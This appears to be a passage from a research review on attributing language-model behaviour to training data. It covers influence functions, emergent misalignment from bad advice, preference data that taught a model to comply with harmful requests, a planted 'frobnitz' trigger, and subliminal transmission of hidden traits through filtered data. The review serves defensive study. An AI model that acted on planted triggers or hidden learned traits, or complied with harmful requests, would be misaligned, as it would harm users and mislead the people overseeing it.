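The measure φ must also change smoothly with the weights, which a count of misaligned answers does not, so Paulo and colleagues replace the count with a smooth substitute. They sample ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model, and a second model scores each answer for alignment. They then subtract the question's average score from each answer's score and weight the gradient of that answer's log-probability by the difference. Aligned and misaligned answers to the same question get weights with opposite signs,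 so anything they share, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancels out.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it has about 281 trillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual solution, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately and ignores any curvature between them.

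If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient for W is δaᵀ. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, estimates the curvature from the average of aaᵀ and the average of δδᵀ. In the example, these averages are matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, or about 34 million numbers in total. Inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation.

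K-FAC averages over inputs and output gradients separately, which assumes that their sizes are unrelated. The eigenvectors of the two small matrices give a set of directions in which W can change. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction, meaning the average squared gradient, by multiplying one eigenvalue from each matrix, for instance 4 × 0.5 = 2. If large inputs and large gradients tend to occur together, the true average might be 5. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but replaces the product with the average squared gradient measured on the training data.

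Researchers have to decide which layers to use when computing the scores. Luo and colleagues used the feed-forward layers. Kowal and colleagues mostly used the attention layers, and also tried using only every fifth or sixth layer. The resulting scores usually had a correlation above 0.9 with those from all layers, but for two of the data sets it was only 0.6 to 0.7.

### From gradients to activations

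The simplest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian, which assumes equal curvature in every direction. The score is then the dot product of ∇φ and −∇L. Paulo and colleagues also divide by the lengths of both gradients, so their gradient similarity depends only on the angle between them. This measure did almost as well as EK-FAC in their retraining tests.

Dividing by length can cause problems, though. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a different influence score to study refusals in a small Llama model. When they divided it by the length of the gradient, the new scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the old ones, and the expected order of harmful and harmless examples reversed.

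Kowal and colleagues were more concerned about the choice of φ. If φ is the probability of a particular answer, the highest scores may go to examples that share that answer's wording or subject matter. They demonstrated this with an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. The ordinary influence function gave its highest scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

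Their alternative, Concept Influence, measures a training example's influence on a direction in the model's activations, the numbers a layer produces as it processes text. Let a(x) be the activations for text x, and let v be a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". The influence function stays the same, except that it now measures the effect on v·a(x), the extent to which the activations point along v.

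Kowal and colleagues then simplify this score in steps. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The matrix M describes how a push on the activations for the training example carries over through the shared weights to the activations for the test question. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus signs, but keeping them makes the signs consistent across rows.

| Score | Formula | Simplification |
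|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | −∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L | None beyond the choice of v |
| Without the Hessian | −vᵀMg | Equal curvature in all directions |
| Without M | −v·g | Every push carries over unchanged |
| Projection difference | v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | Two sets of activations replace −g |
| Vector filter | v·a(x, y) | The model's own response is ignored |

In the last two rows, x is the training prompt, y is the training response and y′ is the response the model would have given anyway. Projection difference, which comes from earlier work on persona vectors (activation directions for character traits), measures how much further y points along v than y′ does. Replacing −g with this difference is plausible because training makes y more likely. But Kowal and colleagues give it only as an approximate relation, and the two vectors may not point the same way.

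Removing M is the most drastic step for anyone interested in behaviour outside the training distribution. The test question appears in the formula only through M, so without M the scores would be the same whether the test question was close to the training data or far from it.

The retraining tests fit this concern. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four data sets (biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to school maths problems), each half flawed and half benign. They then retrained without the highest- or lowest-scoring examples. Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions throughout. Projection difference and the vector filter also beat ordinary influence functions on "evil" when the training data resembled the test, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths problems, projection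 difference became less reliable and the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting time spent on the Hessian. The two faster methods are less accurate, but their speed can be worth it when the data are ordinary. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of assistant conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

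### Attribution for preference training

In preference training, each example contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the accepted response. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) adapts activation-based scoring to this format. It represents each training pair by the average activations for the accepted response minus those for the rejected one. It represents a change in behaviour in the same way, by the activations for the trained model's answer minus those for the original model's answer. All activations are computed with the original model, from before preference training, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

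Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its 378,341 preference pairs. They clustered the scores for a sample of prompts and training pairs, and noticed that preference training had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, the model almost never gave harmful answers before preference training, but did so 7.6% of the time afterwards. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but in many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

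For the retraining test, the researchers averaged the change vectors from 150 other prompts, used the average to rank all the training pairs, and removed the highest-ranked pairs. They compared this probe ranking with choosing pairs by the gradient-based method LESS, by a language model's ratings of how toxic the responses were, and at random.

| Rate of harmful answers | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
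|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient method | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity rating | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The best method depends on how much data the developer is willing to remove. The gradient and toxicity rankings worked better for removing 3,000 pairs, but the probe worked best for removing 30,000, reducing harmful answers by about 63%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy for pairs that differ more from the test prompts. The probe was also cheaper, at about $30 for the whole data set compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings. The reported confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts. The three random removals, which should have had little effect, differ by 1.5 points, so differences of about a point between methods may be due to chance.

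They also tried swapping the accepted and rejected responses. Swapping 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe ranking lowered the rate to 1.7%. Some of that reduction did not depend on the ranking, because swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%. With 12,000 swaps, the rate was 6.3% using the probe ranking and 2.6% using the gradient method.

### Ranking examples that are all bad

A ranking can do well on mixed data just by separating bad examples from good ones. Paulo and colleagues ruled this out by using only bad advice, in three data sets about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for a single pass using LoRA at rank 32. They then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had Qwen 3 32B rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 9, counting ratings below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

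Paulo and colleagues trained on each filtered data set 12 times, combining four sets of initial adapter weights with three data orders. The earlier figures for career advice come from these runs. Removing the top fifth lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40%, and removing the bottom fifth raised it to almost 55%. The smaller number of training updates on filtered data does not explain these changes. When the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of updates, the results were almost the same.

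The influence scores were compared with a ranking from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice unsafe, but with different probabilities, so it could rank the examples. Removing the fifth of the examples ranked most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the fifth ranked least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

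WildGuard is a fairly weak competitor because its developers did not design its probabilities to distinguish between degrees of bad advice. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those with the highest WildGuard scores. The examples that are easiest to recognize as bad are therefore not necessarily the ones that most change the model, and a developer who wants to prevent the change should not judge an attribution method by how well it recognizes bad data.

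One of the responses ranked most influential tells a person returning to work to claim that they spent their career gap undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a software engineer that HTML and CSS (languages for laying out web pages) are the most important skills for managing servers and deployments. One of the least influential responses recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but could pass for a careless answer.

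A language model rated the examples on several qualities, and the influence scores correlated moderately with its ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. But selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted very little. Paulo and colleagues admit they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

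Paulo and colleagues found that training on only low-influence examples generally still produced a misaligned model, although the lowest 1% barely raised the misalignment rate even with many repetitions. They sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group alone. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores are informative beyond the extremes.

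These results also show that an example's effect depends on what else is in the data. A random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than the whole data set, so the other 95% can't all have increased it. The next section covers cases like this, where the effects of individual examples don't add up to the effect of the whole data set.

### Other questions and other models

An influence score might reflect only how closely a training example resembles the test questions behind φ. To check this, Paulo and colleagues divided their 44 questions into three groups: everyday personal advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety and harm. Scores calculated from one group predicted which examples would raise misalignment on the other two groups almost as well as scores calculated from those groups themselves. This is encouraging because the persona questions differ much more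 from career advice than the safety questions do.

Changing the model made a larger difference. Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential fifth. But which examples were most influential often differed between models. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other data sets it was sometimes negative. Two seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs explain only a small part of the differences between models.

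Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from other models still worked to some extent, but the gap between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from models in the same family were not consistently better substitutes.

Luo and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer. They used a ranking from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to choose which training responses to rewrite in three other models, and generally saw much larger effects than when they chose responses at random. In some cases this ranking worked better than the model's own. The two results are compatible, since a ranking from another model can be much better than chance and still usually be worse than the model's own. A developer without enough compute to rank examples with a large model could reasonably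 start with a small one, but would need to test the ranking on the large model before relying on it.

### Reweighting and rewriting

Removing influential examples does not always work. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that targeted filtering had little effect on most of the behaviours they studied in OLMo models fine-tuned on broad data. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. The finding is not settled, since a commenter on the post tried a quick replication in which removing bold text from the right examples did help.

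Luo and colleagues considered whether such failures come from choosing the wrong examples or from using them in the wrong way. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false premise. They set φ to the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions. They then scored 64,000 general fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring. They call these "helpful" and "harmful", although the labels refer only to the predicted effect on abstention.

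They then retrained four models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. The influence formula is supposed to predict the effects of deletion and doubling, but those effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the responses was much more effective. Luo and colleagues kept each selected prompt but replaced its response with a refusal, such as a statement that the model could not verify the question's premises. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined to answer.

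| Model | Original data | Random rewritten | "Helpful" rewritten | "Harmful" rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Training on 1,600 additional refusals predictably makes a model refuse more often, but adding the same number by rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect in most cases. Replacing the responses with agreement to help made the model refuse less often, and rewriting more examples generally made either effect larger.

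Some of the extra refusals were mistakes. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after Luo and colleagues rewrote the "harmful" examples. But the models had not learned to refuse everything. Refusals increased most for the kinds of question used to calculate the scores, and for questions that merely lacked context, influence-based rewriting was often less effective than random rewriting.

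Rewriting also worked better than reweighting when they repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B, but choosing examples by influence helped less consistently. Replacing the responses in "helpful" examples with agreement to help lowered the model's score on one jailbreak test from 0.79 to 0.33, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.35. On another test, HarmBench, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 after rewriting "helpful" examples and to 0.63 after rewriting random ones.

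The success of rewriting does not show that the influence function predicts the effect of deleting examples. Rewriting changes the gradient ∇L(z, θ), so the original score does not predict the effect of rewriting either, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the scores can be used to identify prompts where a different response would teach the model something about the target behaviour. Many of the selected prompts concerned unanswerable questions, and some of the original responses gave an answer when they should have abstained. This helps to explain why rewriting the "harmful" examples was so effective in three of the four models.

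Paulo and colleagues had more success with deletion, perhaps because their task was easier. They removed a fifth of a data set in which every example contained bad advice, while Luo and colleagues removed at most 5% of a general mixture that mostly had nothing to do with abstention.

### What a successful retraining test establishes

In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the predictions that passed the test were about groups of 1,180 examples, a fifth of the data. The test is good evidence that the high-scoring group contributed more than a typical group of that size. It is much weaker evidence about any particular example, because a ranking can misplace many individual examples and still have the right groups at the top and bottom.

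The test also applies to a particular model, data set and behaviour measure. Paulo and colleagues' results support using OLMo's scores to reduce OLMo's misaligned answers after training on this career advice, and give some support for using the scores on other types of question. They do not show that the same examples would matter as much to Llama or in a larger data set.

A successful test also doesn't show why the examples matter. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples, the share of bad answers to career questions fell from about 95% to just under 80%. So the scores may partly measure how strongly an example teaches bad career advice, as well as how readily that advice spreads to other subjects. A developer who wanted to keep the narrow behaviour and prevent only the spread would have to measure both after retraining.

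## When do the contributions of examples fail to add up?

Researchers usually predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the examples' influence scores. The sum can be wrong even when every score is exact, because the effect of removing one example can depend on whether another is still in the training set.

Let wᵢ be the weight of example i in training, with 1 for present and 0 for removed, and let φ be the behaviour measure after training. Near the full data set, a second-order expansion gives

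φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ − 1) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ(wᵢ − 1)(wⱼ − 1)

where gᵢ is the influence score of example i, and Cᵢⱼ is the rate at which that score changes as example j gains weight. Removing example i alone changes φ by −gᵢ + ½Cᵢᵢ. Removing i and j together changes it by −gᵢ − gⱼ + ½Cᵢᵢ + ½Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢⱼ. The joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects by Cᵢⱼ, so this cross term is the interaction between the two examples.

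A group of k examples has k scores but k(k − 1)/2 cross terms, one for each pair. The groups of 1,180 examples that Paulo and colleagues removed each contain 695,610 pairs. If every score were 1 and every cross term subtracted 0.001, the cross terms would cancel about 696 of the 1,180 units of change that the scores predict. If the cross terms had mixed signs, they would largely cancel one another, and the sum of the scores would be a good prediction.

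### Redundant and complementary examples

In the simplest cases, two examples are redundant if either is enough to teach the model a behaviour, and complementary if the model learns the behaviour only from both together.

| | Either example is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| φ | w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |
| Influence score of each example | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one | 0 | −1 |
| Predicted effect of removing both | 0 | −2 |
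| Actual effect of removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Cross term | −1 | +1 |

When two examples are redundant, each scores zero, so a developer who deletes only high-scoring examples will keep both, even though they cause the behaviour. When two examples are complementary, adding their scores counts the same effect twice. The Shapley value gives each example half the credit in both cases, so a developer can't use it to work out whether removing one example would help.

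Examples whose effects add in log-odds can also look redundant when their effects are measured in rates, because a rate can't exceed 100%. If a model starts with log-odds of −2 for a harmful answer and each of two examples adds 4, the rate is 11.9% with neither example, 88.1% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing only one example lowers the rate by about 12 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by about 88.

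Larger data sets often contain many examples that teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that returns the same token for every input. They varied the number of differently worded documents about each fact and checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents above all others. With one document per fact, TRAK, a gradient-based method, found the right document for 88% of the questions. With 50 documents per fact, only 7% of its 50 top-ranked documents were about the right fact. For EK-FAC, another attribution method, the figure fell from 70% to 45%. Random ranking would have scored 2% throughout.

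Yu and colleagues explain these failures mainly by dilution. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the usual score averages them with the rest. When they kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens and changed the loss so that tokens the model already predicts confidently still contribute to the score, EK-FAC found all 50 documents. But each document may still matter little individually, since the model would probably learn the fact from the other 49.

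Their retraining test on real facts suggests that redundancy can extend well beyond examples that state the same fact. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5, on about 1.6 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. According to annotators' labels, 11,522 of the examples stated one of these facts. Retraining without any of them lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by only 9 points, from about 86%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC with the changed loss lowered accuracy by 44 points, although they included only 27% of the labelled examples. The highest-ranked examples included some that taught the general pattern of answers to a type of question. Removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by about 15 points.

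*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of complementarity. The researchers trained small models from scratch, rather than fine-tuning them, on web text and arithmetic in four formats. They trained the models on problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems that add and then multiply. One format, worked examples, sets out every step of a calculation. Another, primitive facts, gives isolated results such as 88 × 2 = 176.

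The researchers continued training a 152-million-parameter model from the point where it first solved some of the problems, deleting the same amount of data each time. The model solved 148 problems on average after random deletion, 126 after the deletion of all primitive facts, and none after the deletion of all worked examples, even though the primitive facts remained. The primitive facts therefore added 22 solved problems when the worked examples were present and none when they were absent, an interaction of at least 22 problems. This may be partly because only the worked examples use the test's format.

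Redundancy and complementarity also occur in image data. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed *ProxySPEX*, a method that searches for groups of inputs with a joint effect, and applied it to the training images of a classifier. The redundant groups it found tended to contain near-duplicates, while the complementary groups often combined images from different classes.

### When the sum of the scores is reliable

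If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, a model's output may change almost linearly with them. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied when this happens. They define kernel behaviour by two conditions: each step changes the output by approximately its gradient times the change in the weights, and that gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning. For ordinary gradient descent with one example per step, the change in the output on a test input x at step t is then

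f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ −ηχₜ K(x, xₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, xₜ is the training example, and χₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on that example. The kernel K(x, xₜ) is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and xₜ, both computed at the starting weights. When the kernel is large, changing the output on one input also strongly changes the output on the other.

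Malladi and colleagues found that this description often worked on 14 language tasks if they turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank question, such as "This is [great/terrible]" after a film review. Their theory suggests that this is because pre-training has already taught the model to fill in blanks, so χ is small and the weights don't have to move much. The experiments used small classification data sets and models that fill in masked words, which is quite different from fine-tuning a chat model on thousands of long answers.

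Under kernel behaviour, the total change in the output is a sum with one term per training step, but the effects of removing examples still needn't add up, because χₜ depends on what the model has already learned from other examples. Suppose a model's output is a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and we train it to convergence on two examples that both have a target of 1. Removing either example has no effect, because the other still brings the output to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. The examples are fully redundant even though the model is linear. Sums of influence scores become reliable when training is also short enough, or the examples different enough, that learning from one example doesn't much reduce the error on another.

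The optimizer can also keep contributions from adding up. Early in training, the common optimizer Adam behaves much like a rule that moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction opposite to its gradient. Under that rule, two examples in one batch that push a weight the same way move it no further than either would alone.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested sums of scores over groups of training examples in simpler models. The predicted effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects of removing the groups, but were often far off in size. They also showed theoretically that the correlation need not always hold. Their result makes Paulo and colleagues' success with removing fifths of a data set less surprising, since that test only required ranking the effects correctly.

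Lee and colleagues tested whether more precise scores add up. They used MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which differentiates the final loss backwards through every training step, so each score is the exact derivative for that run. They scored every block of 512 tokens, then removed random groups of 256 blocks (1% of the total) and retrained from the same checkpoint. In four windows of 100 training steps, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was between 0.86 and 0.99, so the scores added up well for groups of this size.

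The contributions of examples did not add up over long runs. At 256 blocks per step, the scores' correlation with retraining in the 86-million-parameter model was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step until nearly half the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting this growth made the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2. An exact derivative is of little use if removing 1% of the data moves the model far outside the range where the derivative is a good approximation.

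Summing the scores would also have failed to predict the effect of deleting a whole format. Worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, but their average score was close to zero. With all of them deleted, the model solved no problems. The comparison is not exact, because the deletion experiment ran for much longer than the scoring window and measured correct answers instead of loss.

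### The same examples in different starting models

Examples can also interact with the starting model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) asked a "teacher" language model with an unusual preference, such as a love of owls, to write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the preference, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same starting model, on the filtered sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. When the teacher and student had different starting models, the preference usually did not transfer.

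Linear approximation helps to explain this. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + τ, where τ is the small change that created the preference. If J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs on some input differ from the student's by about Jτ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ. The dot product of this movement with τ is

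τᵀ(ηJᵀJτ) = η‖Jτ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a single small step. The argument assumes that both models began at θ₀. Without a shared starting point, matching the teacher's numbers need not move the student in the direction that produced the preference.

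The number sequences alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Someone who read every example would find nothing about owls, and someone who tested the data on another model might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

The starting model can matter even for an openly taught skill. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code. Neither dataset contained arithmetic, and neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the web model solved 26 and the code model 130. The interaction between the starting model and the arithmetic data is therefore 130 − 26 − 0 + 0 = 104 problems. Some of this gap is a difference in learning speed. In separate experiments with longer training and a random part of the data removed, the web model solved 129.5 problems on average and the code model 160.5.

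### Agreement between seeds

If a score depends on what the model has learned from other examples, it may also depend on the order in which the model sees them. Two studies seem to conflict on this. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with two seeds and found that the influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.00 to 0.08 between seeds of their 86-million-parameter model, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

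The two methods estimate different quantities. MAGIC scores describe one run, with its particular data order and optimizer state, and Lee and colleagues checked them by repeating that run with some blocks missing. Paulo and colleagues computed gradients at the end of training, so their scores contain no direct information about when the model saw each example. They then tested an example's typical effect by averaging the results of 12 retraining runs.

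Fine-tuned models also share their starting weights, which probably makes their final gradients more alike. But shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. When Lee and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint on identical blocks and changed only the batch size, the optimizer or a numerical setting, the correlations between rankings still ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

The behaviour measure and the data probably also matter. Within a single window, the rankings for Lee and colleagues' eight test problems often agreed poorly with one another (correlations of 0.08 to 0.42), whereas Paulo and colleagues combined 44 questions into one measure. Two blocks of random arithmetic in the same format are almost interchangeable, so chance variation in training could easily determine which ranks higher. Pieces of bad advice differ in more lasting ways, such as how wrong or overconfident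 they are.

A score can agree closely across seeds and still be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues also tried a simple gradient similarity at one checkpoint, which ignores the order of the data. Its correlation with the results of retraining was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. A developer who plans to train again needs an estimate of an example's average effect over seeds, but if she wants to explain why one finished model behaves as it does, she needs a score for that run, even if it would be useless for the next one.

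Patterns across formats were more stable than the scores of individual blocks. Worked examples and primitive facts had 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of the extreme scores while the skill was emerging, and they remained overrepresented when the seed, batch size or optimizer changed. For these models, it is therefore much safer to attribute an effect to a format than to individual blocks.

### Examples that change later data

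In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives rewards for them and learns to produce more of those that earned high rewards. An early response can therefore affect which responses the model later learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define what would have happened if the model had not learned from a particular response. Replay keeps all the later data as they were. Intervention keeps everything before that response fixed, but lets the altered model collect new data afterwards.

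Rege's update rule for a learner with two options illustrates the difference. Suppose option A always earns a reward of 1 and B never does, and the learner initially chooses each half the time. After a reward for A, the rule raises the log-odds of choosing A by the learning rate, here 0.5, divided by the current probability of choosing A. If the learner chooses A in the first round, its log-odds rise by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 73.1%. The table gives the probability after a second round.

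| Second choice | With learning from round one | Without it | Replay effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.3% | 73.1% | +11.2 points |
| B | 73.1% | 50.0% | +23.1 points |

The original learner chooses A in the second round with probability 73.1%, so the average replay effect is 14.4 points. But a learner that had learned nothing in the first round would choose A only half the time in the second, and would miss more rewards. When we let each learner make its own second choice, the average final probability is 81.3% for the original learner and 61.6% for the other, a difference of 19.8 points. Replay leaves out the 5.3 points that come from different later data.

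Rege proves that the effect of an intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction of this kind. The correction can be large enough to give the replay effect and the intervention effect opposite signs, and in general replays cannot determine it. The recorded data are enough in one special case, where the learner affects future data only through choices with known probabilities and the altered learner makes no choice that the original would never have made. Reweighting the records by the new probabilities then gives the intervention's effect. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts may come close to this case, since a developer can compute the probability of each response, but a small change in those probabilities over many long responses can make the weights very uneven.

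### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient-based methods can find the responses that taught a model a known behaviour. The behaviour was a meaningless association, writing "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the word "frobnitz". Nautiyal first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B this association weakly with ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT.

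An earlier, closely matched experiment supports the claim that the bonus caused much of the behaviour. Retraining without the rewarded responses lowered the rate of QZXBT on test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses made no difference. However, one model retrained without the rewarded responses still produced the word about 65% of the time, because of the initial ten examples.

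In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked all the responses, took as many from the top as had earned the bonus in total, and measured what share of these had earned it. One ranking used the similarity between each training step's gradient and a gradient for producing the trigger word. As a control, another used only the length of each training step's gradient, which contains no information about the behaviour.

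| Correct responses in the selection | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The control did about as well as the method, so the first and last rows alone would probably mislead a researcher into thinking that the method worked. The control did well for a reason specific to GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. If all the rewards are equal, the group has no effect on the weights. The planted bonus makes rewards differ, so the steps that contain it tend to have larger gradients, regardless of what the model learns from them.

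Both rankings therefore mostly separated steps that changed the model from steps that did not. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about 3 points of chance. All the responses in a step also shared one gradient, so no ranking could have separated the rewarded ones from the others.

Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for newly generated responses at step 100. By then, 82–93% of responses contained QZXBT, and those without it were unusual for the model. The average log-probability of a response's tokens, a measure of fluency, identified the trigger responses at least as well as any gradient method applied to the same responses.

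After an adjustment for fluency, the results depended on the seed. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a response with the trigger above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Gradient direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds, while gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. A new set of responses from the same seed-1 model also lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly different from chance. Confidence intervals based on one set of responses would not have revealed this instability.

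The clearest signal came from individual tokens. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger tokens with a target gradient taken from natural occurrences of QZXBT in the model's responses. Their cosine similarity was positive with all three seeds (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). When the target instead came from an artificial response that began with QZXBT, the similarity was close to zero or negative. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that averaging over a whole document can hide a few informative tokens.

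However, the planted behaviour in both experiments was recognizable from particular words. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a simple search for matching words found nearly all the right documents without using gradients. Emergent misalignment has no trigger word whose gradient a researcher could isolate, and insecure code may share almost no vocabulary with an answer about enslaving humans.

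## How do training interventions change what the data teach?

A developer who cannot find the responsible examples, or needs to keep them, can change the conditions under which the model learns from them. She can add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, steer the model's activations towards it, block a direction in the activations, or penalize the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Any of these may lower the rate of harmful answers after training, but the lower rate could mean that the model learned less from the data, learned something different, or learned to associate the harmful behaviour with a cue that the test did not contain.

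### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A typical inoculation prompt is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the developer leaves it out at test time. Two teams published the method in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1 and put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues mostly fine-tuned smaller open models and put the instruction in the user's message.

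Both teams suggest that if the model already behaves like the examples when it reads the instruction, training has little left to correct. Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let T₀ be the strength of a trait in the starting model under an ordinary prompt, Tₛ its strength under the inoculation prompt, and T* its strength in the training responses. Successful training changes the trait by T* − Tₛ under the inoculation prompt. If a fraction k of this change carries over to ordinary prompts, the trait there ends at

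T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

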